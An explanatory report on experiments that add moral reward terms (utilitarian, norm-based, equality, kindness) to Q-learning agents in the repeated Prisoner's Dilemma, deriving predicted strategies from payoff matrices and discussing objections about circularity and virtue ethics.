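# Testing Moral Rewards in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

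## The game, the learning agents and the question being tested

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Economists, biologists and philosophers have used it since the 1950s to model the conflict between private advantage and the common good. Computer scientists also use it to study reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program (an "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In recent experiments, researchers build a moral aim, such as fairness or following a norm, into that reward. They let the agent play the game thousands of times and then compare its strategy with that of an agent that earns only the game's points.

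### A single round

Both players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual story, they are two arrested accomplices in separate cells, where cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing at the other's expense. The experiments leave out the story and simply award points for each pair of choices. The numbers below come from *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), the running example from here on. Each table cell lists the agent's points first and the opponent's second.

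| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game has four payoffs. T ("temptation"), the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, is 4. R ("reward"), which each player gets for mutual cooperation, is 3. P ("punishment"), which each gets for mutual defection, is 2. S ("sucker's payoff"), the payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 1. In that order, the values give the matrix its name, 4-3-2-1.

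The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma must satisfy T > R > P > S. T > R means that a player facing a cooperator scores more by defecting, a motive Tennant and colleagues call greed. P > S means that a player facing a defector also scores more by defecting, a motive they call fear. Defection is therefore the best reply to either move, and game theorists say that it "dominates" cooperation. R > P means that two players who both defect do worse than if they had both cooperated, getting 2 points each instead of 3. Mutual defection is nevertheless the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

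In the 4-3-2-1 matrix, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating and lowers the opponent's payoff by two, whatever the opponent does (computed here). The pair therefore earns 6 points when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 4 when both do.

A second condition, 2R > T + S, matters when the players meet repeatedly. It ensures that they earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. The condition holds here, since 6 is greater than 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a slightly weaker version, which also allows the two sides to be equal, and notes that only some writers make it part of the definition. Without this condition, the results of a test of moral rewards could be misread. If T were 6 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a pair would earn 7 points when one player defected on a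 cooperator and only 6 when both cooperated (computed here). An agent rewarded for the joint total could then learn to defect on cooperators, and an experimenter who counted defections would mistake it for a selfish one.

### Repetition and the named strategies

In a repeated game, unlike a single round, the opponent's later moves can depend on the agent's earlier ones, which can change the agent's best move. For example, an opponent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Over ten rounds against this opponent, an agent that always defects scores 4 points once and 2 points nine times, for a total of 22, while an agent that always cooperates scores 30 (both totals computed here). Against an opponent that ignores past moves, defection is still the best move in every round.

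Against tit-for-tat, however, an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 31, because there is no eleventh round in which tit-for-tat can retaliate. Two players who both know when the game ends should therefore both defect in the last round. Cooperating in the round before cannot change that, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, real people do not behave this way. In long games with a known end, they play much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

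Theorists usually block the argument by removing the known ending. They either let the game continue after each round with some fixed probability or multiply payoffs by a number below one for each round of delay; the two methods are nearly equivalent mathematically. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but so can constant defection. The folk theorem states that if the players give later rounds enough weight, then for any share of rounds from none to all, some equilibrium has mutual cooperation in exactly that share. Equilibrium theory alone therefore cannot predict which strategy a given agent will end up with, which is much of the reason for running the experiment.

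A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that fixes a move, or a probability of each move, for every possible history of play. Six strategies recur in this report. Always cooperate and always defect make the same move every round, and random cooperates half the time regardless of what has happened. Tit-for-tat is the copying rule described above. Grim trigger, as defined in the University of Helsinki's lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), cooperates until the opponent first defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move brought T or R and changes it if it brought P or S.

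The table shows all six strategies, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The headings give the strategy's own last move first and its opponent's second.

| Strategy | First move | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Random | either | either | either | either | either |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
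| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C (usually) | C | D | D | C |

The last four columns give each strategy's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. These four probabilities are called a conditional policy here. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all cooperate after mutual cooperation. Any two of them paired together will cooperate forever, so an observer could not tell them apart from their moves alone. They behave differently only after a player defects. For example, after defecting against an opponent that does not retaliate, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, whereas win-stay-lose-shift keeps defecting.

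An agent that reacts only to the last round and never randomises has 16 possible conditional policies, because it can make either of two moves after each of four outcomes (computed here). The number grows rapidly with longer memory. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered rules that look back three rounds. Such a rule needs a move for each of 64 histories, plus six entries to get it started, so there are 2 to the 70th power possible strategies, or about 10 to the 21st.

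### The learning agent

A reinforcement learner develops its strategy from the results of its actions instead of having one programmed in. Sandholm and Crites (1996) explain in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that good results should strengthen the tendency to produce an action and bad results should weaken it.

The *state* is what the agent observes before it moves. In the running example, this is the pair of moves from the previous round, which gives the four states that head the columns of the strategy table. The *action* is to cooperate or to defect. The *reward* is a number that arrives after the action. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward once for each round of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point in the next round counts for 0.9 of a point now, and a point ten rounds away for about 0.35. An endless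 run of 3 points per round, starting now, is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 (both figures computed here). *Exploration* means choosing at random some of the time instead of taking the action that currently looks best. Without it, an agent that did well from an early defection might never find out what cooperation would have brought.

Q-learning is a simple and widely used algorithm of this kind. It keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each combination of state and action, which makes eight numbers in this game. Each is a running estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After every round the algorithm corrects one entry:

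Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the larger of the two entries for s′. The part of the bracket before the minus sign is a new estimate of the action's value, and the whole bracket is the difference between that estimate and the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the old estimate.

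The following example of one round uses this report's own arithmetic, with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Suppose that both players cooperated last time and every Q-value is still zero. The agent now defects and the opponent cooperates again, so the agent receives 4 points. The entry for "defect after mutual cooperation" becomes 0 + 0.01 × (4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.04. If the agent had cooperated, it would have received 3 points, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation would have risen to 0.03. The first update therefore favours defection, as one would expect from the dominance argument.

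Later rounds affect the update through the middle term. Suppose that, later in training, the same entry has reached 20 and the best entry for the next state is also 20, the discounted value of getting 2 points in every round forever. The agent defects on a cooperator again. The bracket is now 4 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 2, and the entry rises to 20.02. If this opponent punishes defection, the states that follow will have low values, and the middle term will keep this entry low too. No other part of the algorithm represents retaliation. The agent has no model of its opponent and does not know the payoff matrix; it only updates its eight entries using the rewards it receives.

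An agent whose state is only the last pair of moves has no access to the round number, so it cannot treat the final round differently from earlier ones. Backward induction therefore cannot explain any defection it learns, even in a game of fixed length.

### Game reward, moral reward and the comparison

So far r has been the agent's points from the matrix, or *game reward*, but the experimenter can use a different number. A *moral reward term* is a reward computed from the players' actions, or from both players' payoffs, to express a moral aim. Researchers in this field often call the game reward extrinsic and the moral reward intrinsic. Some designs add the moral term to the game reward. Tennant and colleagues replace the game reward with the moral term, so their moral agents still get points in the game, but those points affect learning only where the moral formula uses them.

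The norm penalty deducts 5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and is zero otherwise. If it replaces the 4 points in the worked round above, with the same state, moves and update rule, the entry for defection goes to −0.05 instead of 0.04 (computed here). The agent's first update then discourages defection instead of encouraging it.

The test compares the strategies learned by two agents, one trained on the game reward alone (the *selfish baseline*) and the other on the moral reward. The matrix, algorithm, state, learning rate, discount factor, exploration schedule and opponent are the same for both.

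Changing an agent's reward does not necessarily change the strategy it learns. If the Q-values start at zero, for example, doubling every payoff in the matrix doubles every Q-value. The comparisons between cooperating and defecting come out as before, so with the same random draws the agent makes the same choices. Two very different moral rewards may also lead to the same strategy. And because exploration is random, two runs with an identical reward can end differently, so a single run with each reward would be weak evidence that the reward caused any difference in behavior.

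Keeping the opponent the same is also difficult if the opponent learns. A fixed opponent follows a set rule, such as tit-for-tat, so it is easy to keep the same. A learning opponent updates its policy in response to the agent's moves, so changing the agent's reward will eventually change the opponent's behaviour too. The experimenter can hold the opponent's algorithm and reward constant, but not its behaviour. Any difference in the results then comes from the interaction between the two agents, and it takes more work to determine how much of it is due to the moral reward.

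### From the RAND game to the 2023 study

In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two people play an uneven version of the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times for pennies. As Roth (1993) recounts in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, equilibrium play would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while full cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually made 40 and 65 cents. The mathematician John Nash objected that the hundred rounds were one long game, and he described a strategy for it that is now called grim trigger. About thirty years later the political scientist Robert Axelrod had people submit programs for two computer tournaments. Tit-for-tat won both, and Axelrod later evolved new strategies through simulated selection and mutation. Sandholm and Crites replaced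 the programmed strategies with Q-learners, which they set against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of this work measured success in points or money. Other researchers then began to build single social preferences, such as a dislike of inequality, into the rewards of learning agents. Tennant and colleagues went further by defining several moral rewards within one design and letting the resulting agents learn against one another.

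Their study has six types of agent. The Selfish type learns from the game reward and is the baseline. The Utilitarian type receives the sum of both players' payoffs, and the Deontological type receives the norm penalty. Two types each represent a single virtue. Virtue-equality receives a larger reward the closer the two payoffs are, and Virtue-kindness receives a fixed bonus for cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Virtue-mixed combines equality and kindness, weighted equally in the main experiments. The names allude to Bentham, Kant and Aristotle, but the rewards greatly simplify their philosophies, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge.

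Each type plays every type, including its own, which makes 21 distinct pairings (computed here). Both players are Q-learners that see the last pair of moves. Each pairing plays 100 runs of 10,000 rounds, with a new random seed and starting state for each run, and every Q-value starts at zero. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.01. Tennant and colleagues tried several learning rates, found that they made no difference to the results, and chose the smallest. They tried these rates only with Selfish agents playing each other, however, so the learning rate might still affect results for the moral types.

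The exploration rate starts at 100% and falls linearly to zero by the final round. Tennant and colleagues chose this schedule so that each agent would try both actions in every state often enough, early enough, to learn their value. About 5,000 of an agent's 10,000 moves in a run are random draws (computed here). At the start, every agent faces an effectively random opponent, whatever the opponent's type. By the last round, each agent takes the action with the higher Q-value. Tennant and colleagues also ran a comparison in which each type played its own kind and exploration stayed at 5% throughout.

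The main measurement comes from that last round. For each pairing, Tennant and colleagues count how many of the 100 runs end in mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or exploitation by one side. They also add up the points over the whole run. The same agents play two related games: the Volunteer's Dilemma, which keeps only the greed motive, and the Stag Hunt, which keeps only the fear. As a benchmark, each type also learns against four fixed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and random. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are not included.

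## Writing the moral reward and predicting its effect

An experimenter can predict much of a moral reward's effect from its formula, before training any agent. To do this, the experimenter replaces the points in each cell of the payoff matrix with the reward the agent will receive, then finds the best move in the new matrix. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes this idea from interdependence theory, a part of social psychology. According to that theory, the rules of a game supply a "given matrix", but each player acts on an "effective matrix", which combines the given payoffs with the player's own preferences about who gets what.

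### The formulas

Below, x stands for the agent's points in a round and y for the opponent's.

- Utilitarian reward: x + y
- Norm penalty: −ξ if the agent defects after a round in which the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0
- Equality reward: 1 − |x − y| / (x + y)
- Kindness reward: ξ if the agent cooperates, otherwise 0
- Equality-kindness mixture: β × (equality reward) + (1 − β) × k if the agent cooperates, and β × (equality reward) if it defects

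ξ (xi) is a positive number, which Tennant and colleagues set to 5 to roughly match the largest payoff in the game. The weight β is between 0 and 1. The equality reward never exceeds 1, so the kindness bonus would outweigh it. The mixture therefore uses a rescaled bonus, k, and the calculations in this section assume k = 1.

The utilitarian reward follows Jeremy Bentham's principle that the right action produces the most total utility, measured here in points. The norm penalty represents deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it complies with a duty rather than by its results. The equality and kindness rewards represent virtues, or good character traits. The equality formula is a two-player version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality.

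*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) also sorts the rewards by whether they depend on consequences or on norms. It puts equality and the utilitarian reward together because both are calculated from the players' points, and kindness and the norm penalty together because both are calculated only from moves. This grouping is more useful for predicting behaviour, because the learner receives only the reward's numerical value, not its philosophical label. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) also uses the utilitarian and deontological rewards, to train language models.

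The experimenter's program calculates the reward, so the agent does not have to observe the opponent's points. But the agent's state must include anything that determines which move earns the higher reward. Suppose an agent under the norm penalty could not observe the opponent's last move. Some of its defections would incur a penalty of 5 and others none, with no pattern it could detect, while cooperation would never incur a penalty. Against any opponent that sometimes cooperates, the agent would learn to cooperate in every round, even after the opponent defects, so it would not learn the norm's condition.

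### The matrix under each reward

The table gives the agent's reward for each outcome of a round in the 4-3-2-1 matrix. All columns except the game reward were computed for this report, with β = 0.5 for the mixture.

| Outcome | Game reward | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates, opponent defects | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
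| Agent defects, opponent cooperates | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Comparing the first row with the third shows the agent's best move against a cooperator, and comparing the second with the fourth shows its best move against a defector.

Under the utilitarian reward, an agent that cooperates gets 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 4 against a defector. Cooperation now dominates defection, so the game is no longer a dilemma. In this matrix the reward is 4 plus the number of players who cooperate, so the agent gains as much from the opponent's cooperation as from its own.

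That matters when the game repeats, because the agent can sometimes raise its total by defecting. Suppose the opponent plays win-stay-lose-shift and has just defected while the agent cooperated. Defection earned the opponent T, so it will keep defecting as long as the agent cooperates. The agent would then receive 5 in every round, for a total of 50 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent defects once instead, both players get P and the opponent switches to cooperation. The agent can then cooperate again and receive 6 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 60 = 58 (computed here). A well-trained utilitarian agent should therefore defect in this state. An experimenter who looked only at the single-round matrix would probably mistake that defection for a failure of the moral reward.

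The kindness reward also makes cooperation dominant. Each defection forfeits 5 and no later round can make up for it, so here cooperation is best however the opponent behaves. Utilitarian and kindness agents should therefore end up with the same strategy against many opponents, but behave differently towards the defecting win-stay-lose-shift player.

Utilitarian and kindness agents may also learn at different speeds. In Tennant and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the utilitarian agents took longer to learn to cooperate. In the 4-3-1-0 matrix used there, cooperating raises the utilitarian reward by only 2, compared with 5 for kindness (computed here), and the utilitarian reward also varies with the opponent's move. Both differences would make the advantage of cooperating harder for the utilitarian agents to detect by trial and error.

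The equality reward creates a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. An agent receives 1 if both players cooperate or both defect, and 0.4 if their moves differ, so mutual defection is as good as mutual cooperation. Against an opponent that chooses at random, both moves average 0.7 (computed here), so the agent has no reason to favour either. Every opponent in the 2023 design behaves almost randomly at the start of training, so chance events in the early rounds could decide whether a pair of equality agents settles on cooperation or defection. Tennant and colleagues found in 2024 that equality agents never learned fully cooperative policies, and they attributed this to the same feature of the game.

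### The norm penalty alone

The norm penalty needs a separate table because it depends on the opponent's previous move, not the current one.

| | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Agent defects | −5 | 0 |

After a cooperation, the agent should cooperate. After a defection, both moves earn zero, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

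Later rewards cannot break the tie. An agent can always avoid the penalty by cooperating after every cooperation, so its best possible total future reward is exactly zero, whatever it does now. In the 2023 design, the Q-values start at zero. After an opponent's defection, the agent receives 0 for either move, and the best Q-value in the next state is also 0, so the correction is 0 every time. The Q-values for both moves are therefore still exactly zero after 10,000 rounds (derived here from the update rule).

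The agent's behaviour in these states depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program picks the first of two equal entries and cooperation comes first in the list, the agent will appear to play always cooperate. If defection comes first, it will appear to play tit-for-tat. If the program breaks ties at random, the agent will cooperate half the time after a defection. A reader unaware of the tie could mistake any of these for a strategy learned from the moral reward. An experimenter should report the tie-breaking rule or leave these states out of the results for this agent.

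A similar problem arises in the 2024 experiments, where each agent used a neural network instead of a table, saw only its opponent's latest move, and chose its partners from a population of 16. The deontological agents learned an almost fully cooperative strategy very early, even though they often selected aggressive partners that consistently defected on them. The norm penalty cannot explain why they cooperated after a defection. The network may be the cause, because it uses the same weights for every state. Training that lowers the estimated value of defecting after a cooperation may therefore also lower it after a defection.

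The penalty may, however, explain the choice of partners. The agents in this study made a random move 5% of the time, so they defected by accident in about 2.5% of games. Each accident brought a penalty of 5 if the partner had just cooperated, an average of 0.125 per game, and no penalty if the partner had just defected (the 2.5% and 0.125 are calculated here). An agent that learns from this reward which partners to select therefore has a small incentive to choose defectors. Tennant and colleagues attribute the low overall cooperation in the mostly deontological population to these pairings, in which aggressive agents exploited the deontological ones.

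They also report that smaller values of ξ did not change the overall results. This is expected when the penalty replaces the game reward, because any positive ξ ranks the two moves in the same order and there are no game points for the penalty to outweigh.

### Adding the penalty to the game reward

The size of the penalty, ξ, does matter if the agent also receives its points from the game, x. Its reward is then x − ξ if it defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and x otherwise. In this table, ξ = 5, and each cell lists the reward if the opponent cooperates in the current round, then the reward if the opponent defects.

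| | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 or 1 | 3 or 1 |
| Agent defects | −1 or −3 | 4 or 2 |

Consider a short-sighted learner, one that gives no weight to later rounds. After a cooperation, it does better by cooperating, whatever the opponent does now. After a defection, it does better by defecting, again whatever the opponent does now. It therefore plays tit-for-tat. (Whether it also opens with cooperation depends on the "previous round" that the experimenter supplies as its starting state.)

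The penalty has to exceed 1 to produce tit-for-tat, because defecting always earns one more point than cooperating in the 4-3-2-1 matrix. Below 1, the learner defects in every state. The threshold changes with the payoffs. Tit-for-tat also requires both parts of the reward, because a short-sighted learner with only the game reward always defects, and one with only the penalty has no reason to retaliate.

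The derivation fails for an agent that weighs later rounds. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the discount factor is 0.9, and both players have just defected. If the agent keeps defecting, it gets 2 points per round, for a discounted total of 20. If it cooperates from now on, it gets 1 point now and 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 (computed here). So the agent should cooperate, whereas tit-for-tat would defect. An experimenter who predicts tit-for-tat from this reward must also state the discount factor and the opponent.

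### How much equality the mixture needs

With β = 0.5, the mixture makes cooperation dominant, as the first table shows. Against a constant defector, the agent receives 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, because the kindness bonus outweighs the unequal result. The agent should therefore let the opponent exploit it indefinitely.

A larger β changes this. Against a constant defector, cooperating brings 0.4β + (1 − β) and defecting brings β. Defection pays more when

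β > 0.4β + 1 − β, or β > 1 / 1.6 = 0.625.

Against a constant cooperator, cooperation earns more reward at every value of β, because equality and kindness both favour it. When β is above 0.625, the agent should therefore cooperate with constant cooperators and defect against constant defectors. For a kindness bonus of k, this threshold is k / (k + 0.6), so leaving the bonus at 5 instead of rescaling it would raise the threshold to about 0.89 (computed here).

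In 2023 Tennant and colleagues found that only β above 0.8 ended exploitation. The predicted threshold of 0.625 assumes an opponent that always defects, but a learning opponent sometimes cooperates, which may explain the gap. If the opponent cooperates in a share p of rounds, the threshold rises to 1 / (1.6 − 1.2p). Under the 2023 schedule, even an opponent that always defects when it is not exploring would cooperate in about a quarter of all rounds, because half of its moves are random and half of those are cooperation. The formula gives 0.77 for p = 0.25 and 0.8 for p = 0.29 (all computed here). This is only a rough check, because Q-learning gives recent rounds more influence than early ones and the opponent's behaviour changes in response to the agent. Still, it suggests that a threshold calculated for a constant defector will be too low for an opponent that is still exploring.

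### Inequity aversion and social value orientation

Two other rewards come from research on social preferences, and both keep the game reward and subtract something from it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took theirs from behavioural economics. For player i in a group of N, it is

U_i = r_i − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

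where r_i is the player's own payoff and each sum runs over the other players j. Here α and β have nothing to do with the learning rate or the mixture weight. The first subtraction applies when others have more than the player and the second when they have less. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt, so α is the envy weight and β the guilt weight below.

In the two-player 4-3-2-1 matrix, the agent still receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. It receives 1 minus three times the envy weight when the opponent exploits it, and 4 minus three times the guilt weight when it exploits the opponent (computed here). If the guilt weight exceeds one third, the agent earns a higher reward by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting. Against a defector, it always earns more by defecting, and envy widens the difference. With a guilt weight above one third, the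 result is therefore a coordination game like the one the equality reward creates, except that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. In the present matrix, those weights give −14 to an exploited agent and 3.85 to an exploiting one (computed here). The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma because 3.85 is more than the 3 for mutual cooperation, so a researcher using these weights should predict no improvement over the selfish baseline in a single round. The weights worked in five-player video games where players had to harvest apples without exhausting them or clean a river so that apples would grow, and could also fine one another. Envy increased cooperation there because envious agents punished defectors, but in a game with only two moves, the only way to punish is to defect.

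In those games players earn points at different moments, so comparing their payoffs at any one moment is misleading. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced each payoff inside the two comparisons with a running total that fades over time, and they let every agent see everyone's total. A matrix game does not need this, since both players receive their payoffs at the same time. Using running totals anyway would change the predictions, because part of the gap from a round in which an agent was exploited would carry over into the next, and an envious agent could shrink that gap by exploiting the opponent in turn.

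McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people prefer to divide resources between themselves and others. They express a division of rewards as an angle, θ = atan(average reward of the others / own reward). Each agent has a target angle, θ_SVO, and receives

U_i = r_i − w · |θ_SVO − θ|,

where w sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0° describes an individualist, 45° a "prosocial" agent and 90° an altruist.

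In the 4-3-2-1 matrix, the angle is 45° when the two moves match, about 76° when the opponent exploits the agent and about 14° when the agent exploits the opponent. With the angle in radians, a prosocial agent therefore loses nothing when the moves match and 0.54w when they differ. If w is above about 1.85, a prosocial agent does best by matching the opponent's move, and an altruist does best by always cooperating (all computed here). McKee and colleagues used weights of 0.2 and 0.1 in their games, which resemble those of Hughes and colleagues. If those weights apply to angles in radians, they are far too small to change the best move here.

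The name of a preference can also suggest a different formula from the one in use, so a prediction has to come from the formula itself. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a prosocial orientation as one that maximises collective welfare, which is the utilitarian reward. The 45° target instead favours an equal split, however small the total, and only the game reward that precedes it in the formula makes mutual cooperation better than mutual defection.

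### The charge of circularity

A sceptic could say that the test is circular because the experimenter rewards the agent for cooperating and the agent then cooperates. On this view, the result shows only that Q-learning increases the agent's reward, which nobody doubted.

The objection is mostly right for the kindness reward. Its formula rewards only cooperation, so finding cooperation is almost no evidence about morality. Such a run is still a useful check on the program, since a kindness agent that defects against a fixed opponent probably has a bug. The objection is weaker when the formula does not specify the behaviour. The equality reward's formula does not mention moves, so the experimenter has to work out what it favours in a particular game. If the experimenter writes down this prediction before training, the results can contradict it.

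The predictions below, derived here for the 4-3-2-1 matrix, hold at any discount factor, because a constant opponent does not react to the agent.

| Reward | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward | Defect | Defect |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Kindness | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Equality | Cooperate | Defect |
| Norm penalty | Cooperate | No prediction |
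| Game reward plus norm penalty of 5 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Mixture, β = 0.5 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Mixture, β = 0.9 | Cooperate | Defect |

Every moral reward leads to the same move against the cooperator. An experiment with only that opponent could distinguish moral agents from selfish ones, but not one moral reward from another. Much of the field has made only the first kind of comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the literature and found that researchers modify the reward function more often than any other component. They also found that researchers generally compare an ethical agent with a baseline that has no ethics, rather than with an agent built on a different ethical theory.

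Reasonable predictions about these rewards have turned out to be wrong. In McKee and colleagues' apple-harvesting game, populations made up entirely of altruists earned an average of about 1,553 points together, compared with 588 for individualists. But they scored lower on equality than most other populations, and the rewards went to a small proportion of the agents, a result the researchers call unexpected. The kindness agents in the 2024 study also defected more and more for a time, although their reward favours cooperation in every round. Tennant and colleagues connect this with partner selection, because defecting in that period made other agents more likely to choose a player. Agents chosen more often play more games, which the single-round matrix leaves out.

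Researchers can also test a prediction by reversing the reward. The 2024 study included an antisocial opposite of each moral type, such as an agent that receives the utilitarian reward with a minus sign. The population with a majority of these anti-utilitarians cooperated least, as the formula predicts. The populations dominated by equality agents and by inequality agents cooperated at similar rates, so a prediction that fairness would increase cooperation would have been wrong. The equality formula predicts matching moves, and the equality population did have more rounds in which both players made the same move.

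### The objection from virtue ethics

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) raises a different objection that applies even when every prediction is correct. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that a virtue is a disposition, a fairly stable habit that survives changes in incentives, partners and circumstances. A reward that scores one round at a time can teach an agent to act kindly in training without making kindness a lasting trait. They also object to combining several moral considerations into a single number, because this hides the trade-offs between them and makes it easier for an agent to score well without doing what the designer intended.

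Under the mixture with β = 0.5, agents that behave very differently can earn the same average moral reward. An agent that always cooperates with a constant defector receives 0.7 in every round. An agent that exploits a constant cooperator in 37.5% of rounds, and cooperates in the rest, also averages 0.7 (computed here). Recording equality and kindness separately would reveal the difference and take no extra effort.

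One reply to the first complaint is that the reward is only the means by which the agent learns a disposition. Stenseke (2022) takes this approach in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*. He accepts that virtue ethics concerns what an agent is and not only what it does. In his model, neural networks represent virtues. They determine the agent's actions and change according to whether an action raised or lowered a reward that stands for flourishing. By analogy, a Prisoner's Dilemma agent's disposition is its conditional policy, which remains if the experimenter stops the training and removes the reward.

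This reply works for an agent that has stopped learning, but if learning continues, the disposition can disappear quickly. For example, a kindness agent trained fully against a constant cooperator, with the 2023 learning rate and discount factor, has Q-values after mutual cooperation of 50 for cooperating and 45 for defecting. If the agent is then switched to the game reward with exploration turned off, the value of cooperating falls towards 30. After about 290 rounds it drops below 45 and the agent defects (computed here). By Ghasemi and Crowley's standard, that agent had a profitable habit rather than a virtue.

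An experimenter can at least apply this standard. Ghasemi and Crowley propose changing the agent's partners (a "partner swap") or its incentives (an "incentive flip") and measuring how much of the disposition remains. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it does not show that any agent passes. Some versions of virtue ethics also require more than stability. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) cites Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous person act for the right reasons, and a record of moves in a matrix game cannot show whether an agent meets it.

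Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues recommend keeping the reward and changing the learner's objective, using affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer specifies how a virtuous agent would usually act, and the objective penalises the learner as its action probabilities move away from that pattern. Suppose the pattern is to cooperate 90% of the time. A short-sighted learner gives up one point by cooperating, so it maximises −p − λ(p − 0.9)², where p is its probability of cooperating and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best p is 0.9 − 1/(2λ), or 0.4 for λ = 1 and 0.8 for λ = 5 (computed here). This gives the agent a tendency instead of a score for each act, and the tendency remains when the partner changes. But the designer still has to choose λ, and the learner still maximises one number. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether any of their proposals can avoid this, and suggest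 that if none can, the limitation may belong to standard reinforcement learning.

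## Choosing the payoff matrix

Most of the predictions so far are for the 4-3-2-1 matrix, which Tennant and colleagues used in 2023. Their 2024 population study and *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* both use 4-3-1-0. Axelrod's tournaments used 5-3-1-0, probably the best-known version. All three are Prisoner's Dilemmas with 2R > T + S, and a selfish player should defect in a single round of any of them. Once the reward contains a moral term, the best move can depend on the matrix, so two experimenters could test the same term with different matrices and reach opposite conclusions.

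### The weight on the other player's points

Suppose an agent's reward is x + w·y, where x is its own points, y is the opponent's points, and w is a weight from 0 to 1. Setting w = 0 gives the selfish baseline, and w = 1 gives the utilitarian reward. For values in between, the opponent's points count for less than the agent's own.

Against a cooperator, cooperating brings R + wR and defecting brings T + wS. Cooperation is better when

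w > (T − R) / (R − S).

Against a defector, cooperating brings S + wT and defecting brings P + wP. Cooperation is better when

w > (P − S) / (T − P).

In both fractions, the numerator is what the agent gives up by cooperating, and the denominator is what the opponent gains. The table lists their values for the three matrices, all computed for this report.

| Matrix | w needed with a cooperator | w needed with a defector | Best move at w = 0.4 |
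|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3-2-1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Defect |
| 4-3-1-0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Cooperate |
| 5-3-1-0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | The opposite of the opponent's move |

An experimenter who tried w = 0.4 on 4-3-2-1 would conclude that the moral term has no effect, even though the same term should produce an unconditional cooperator on 4-3-1-0.

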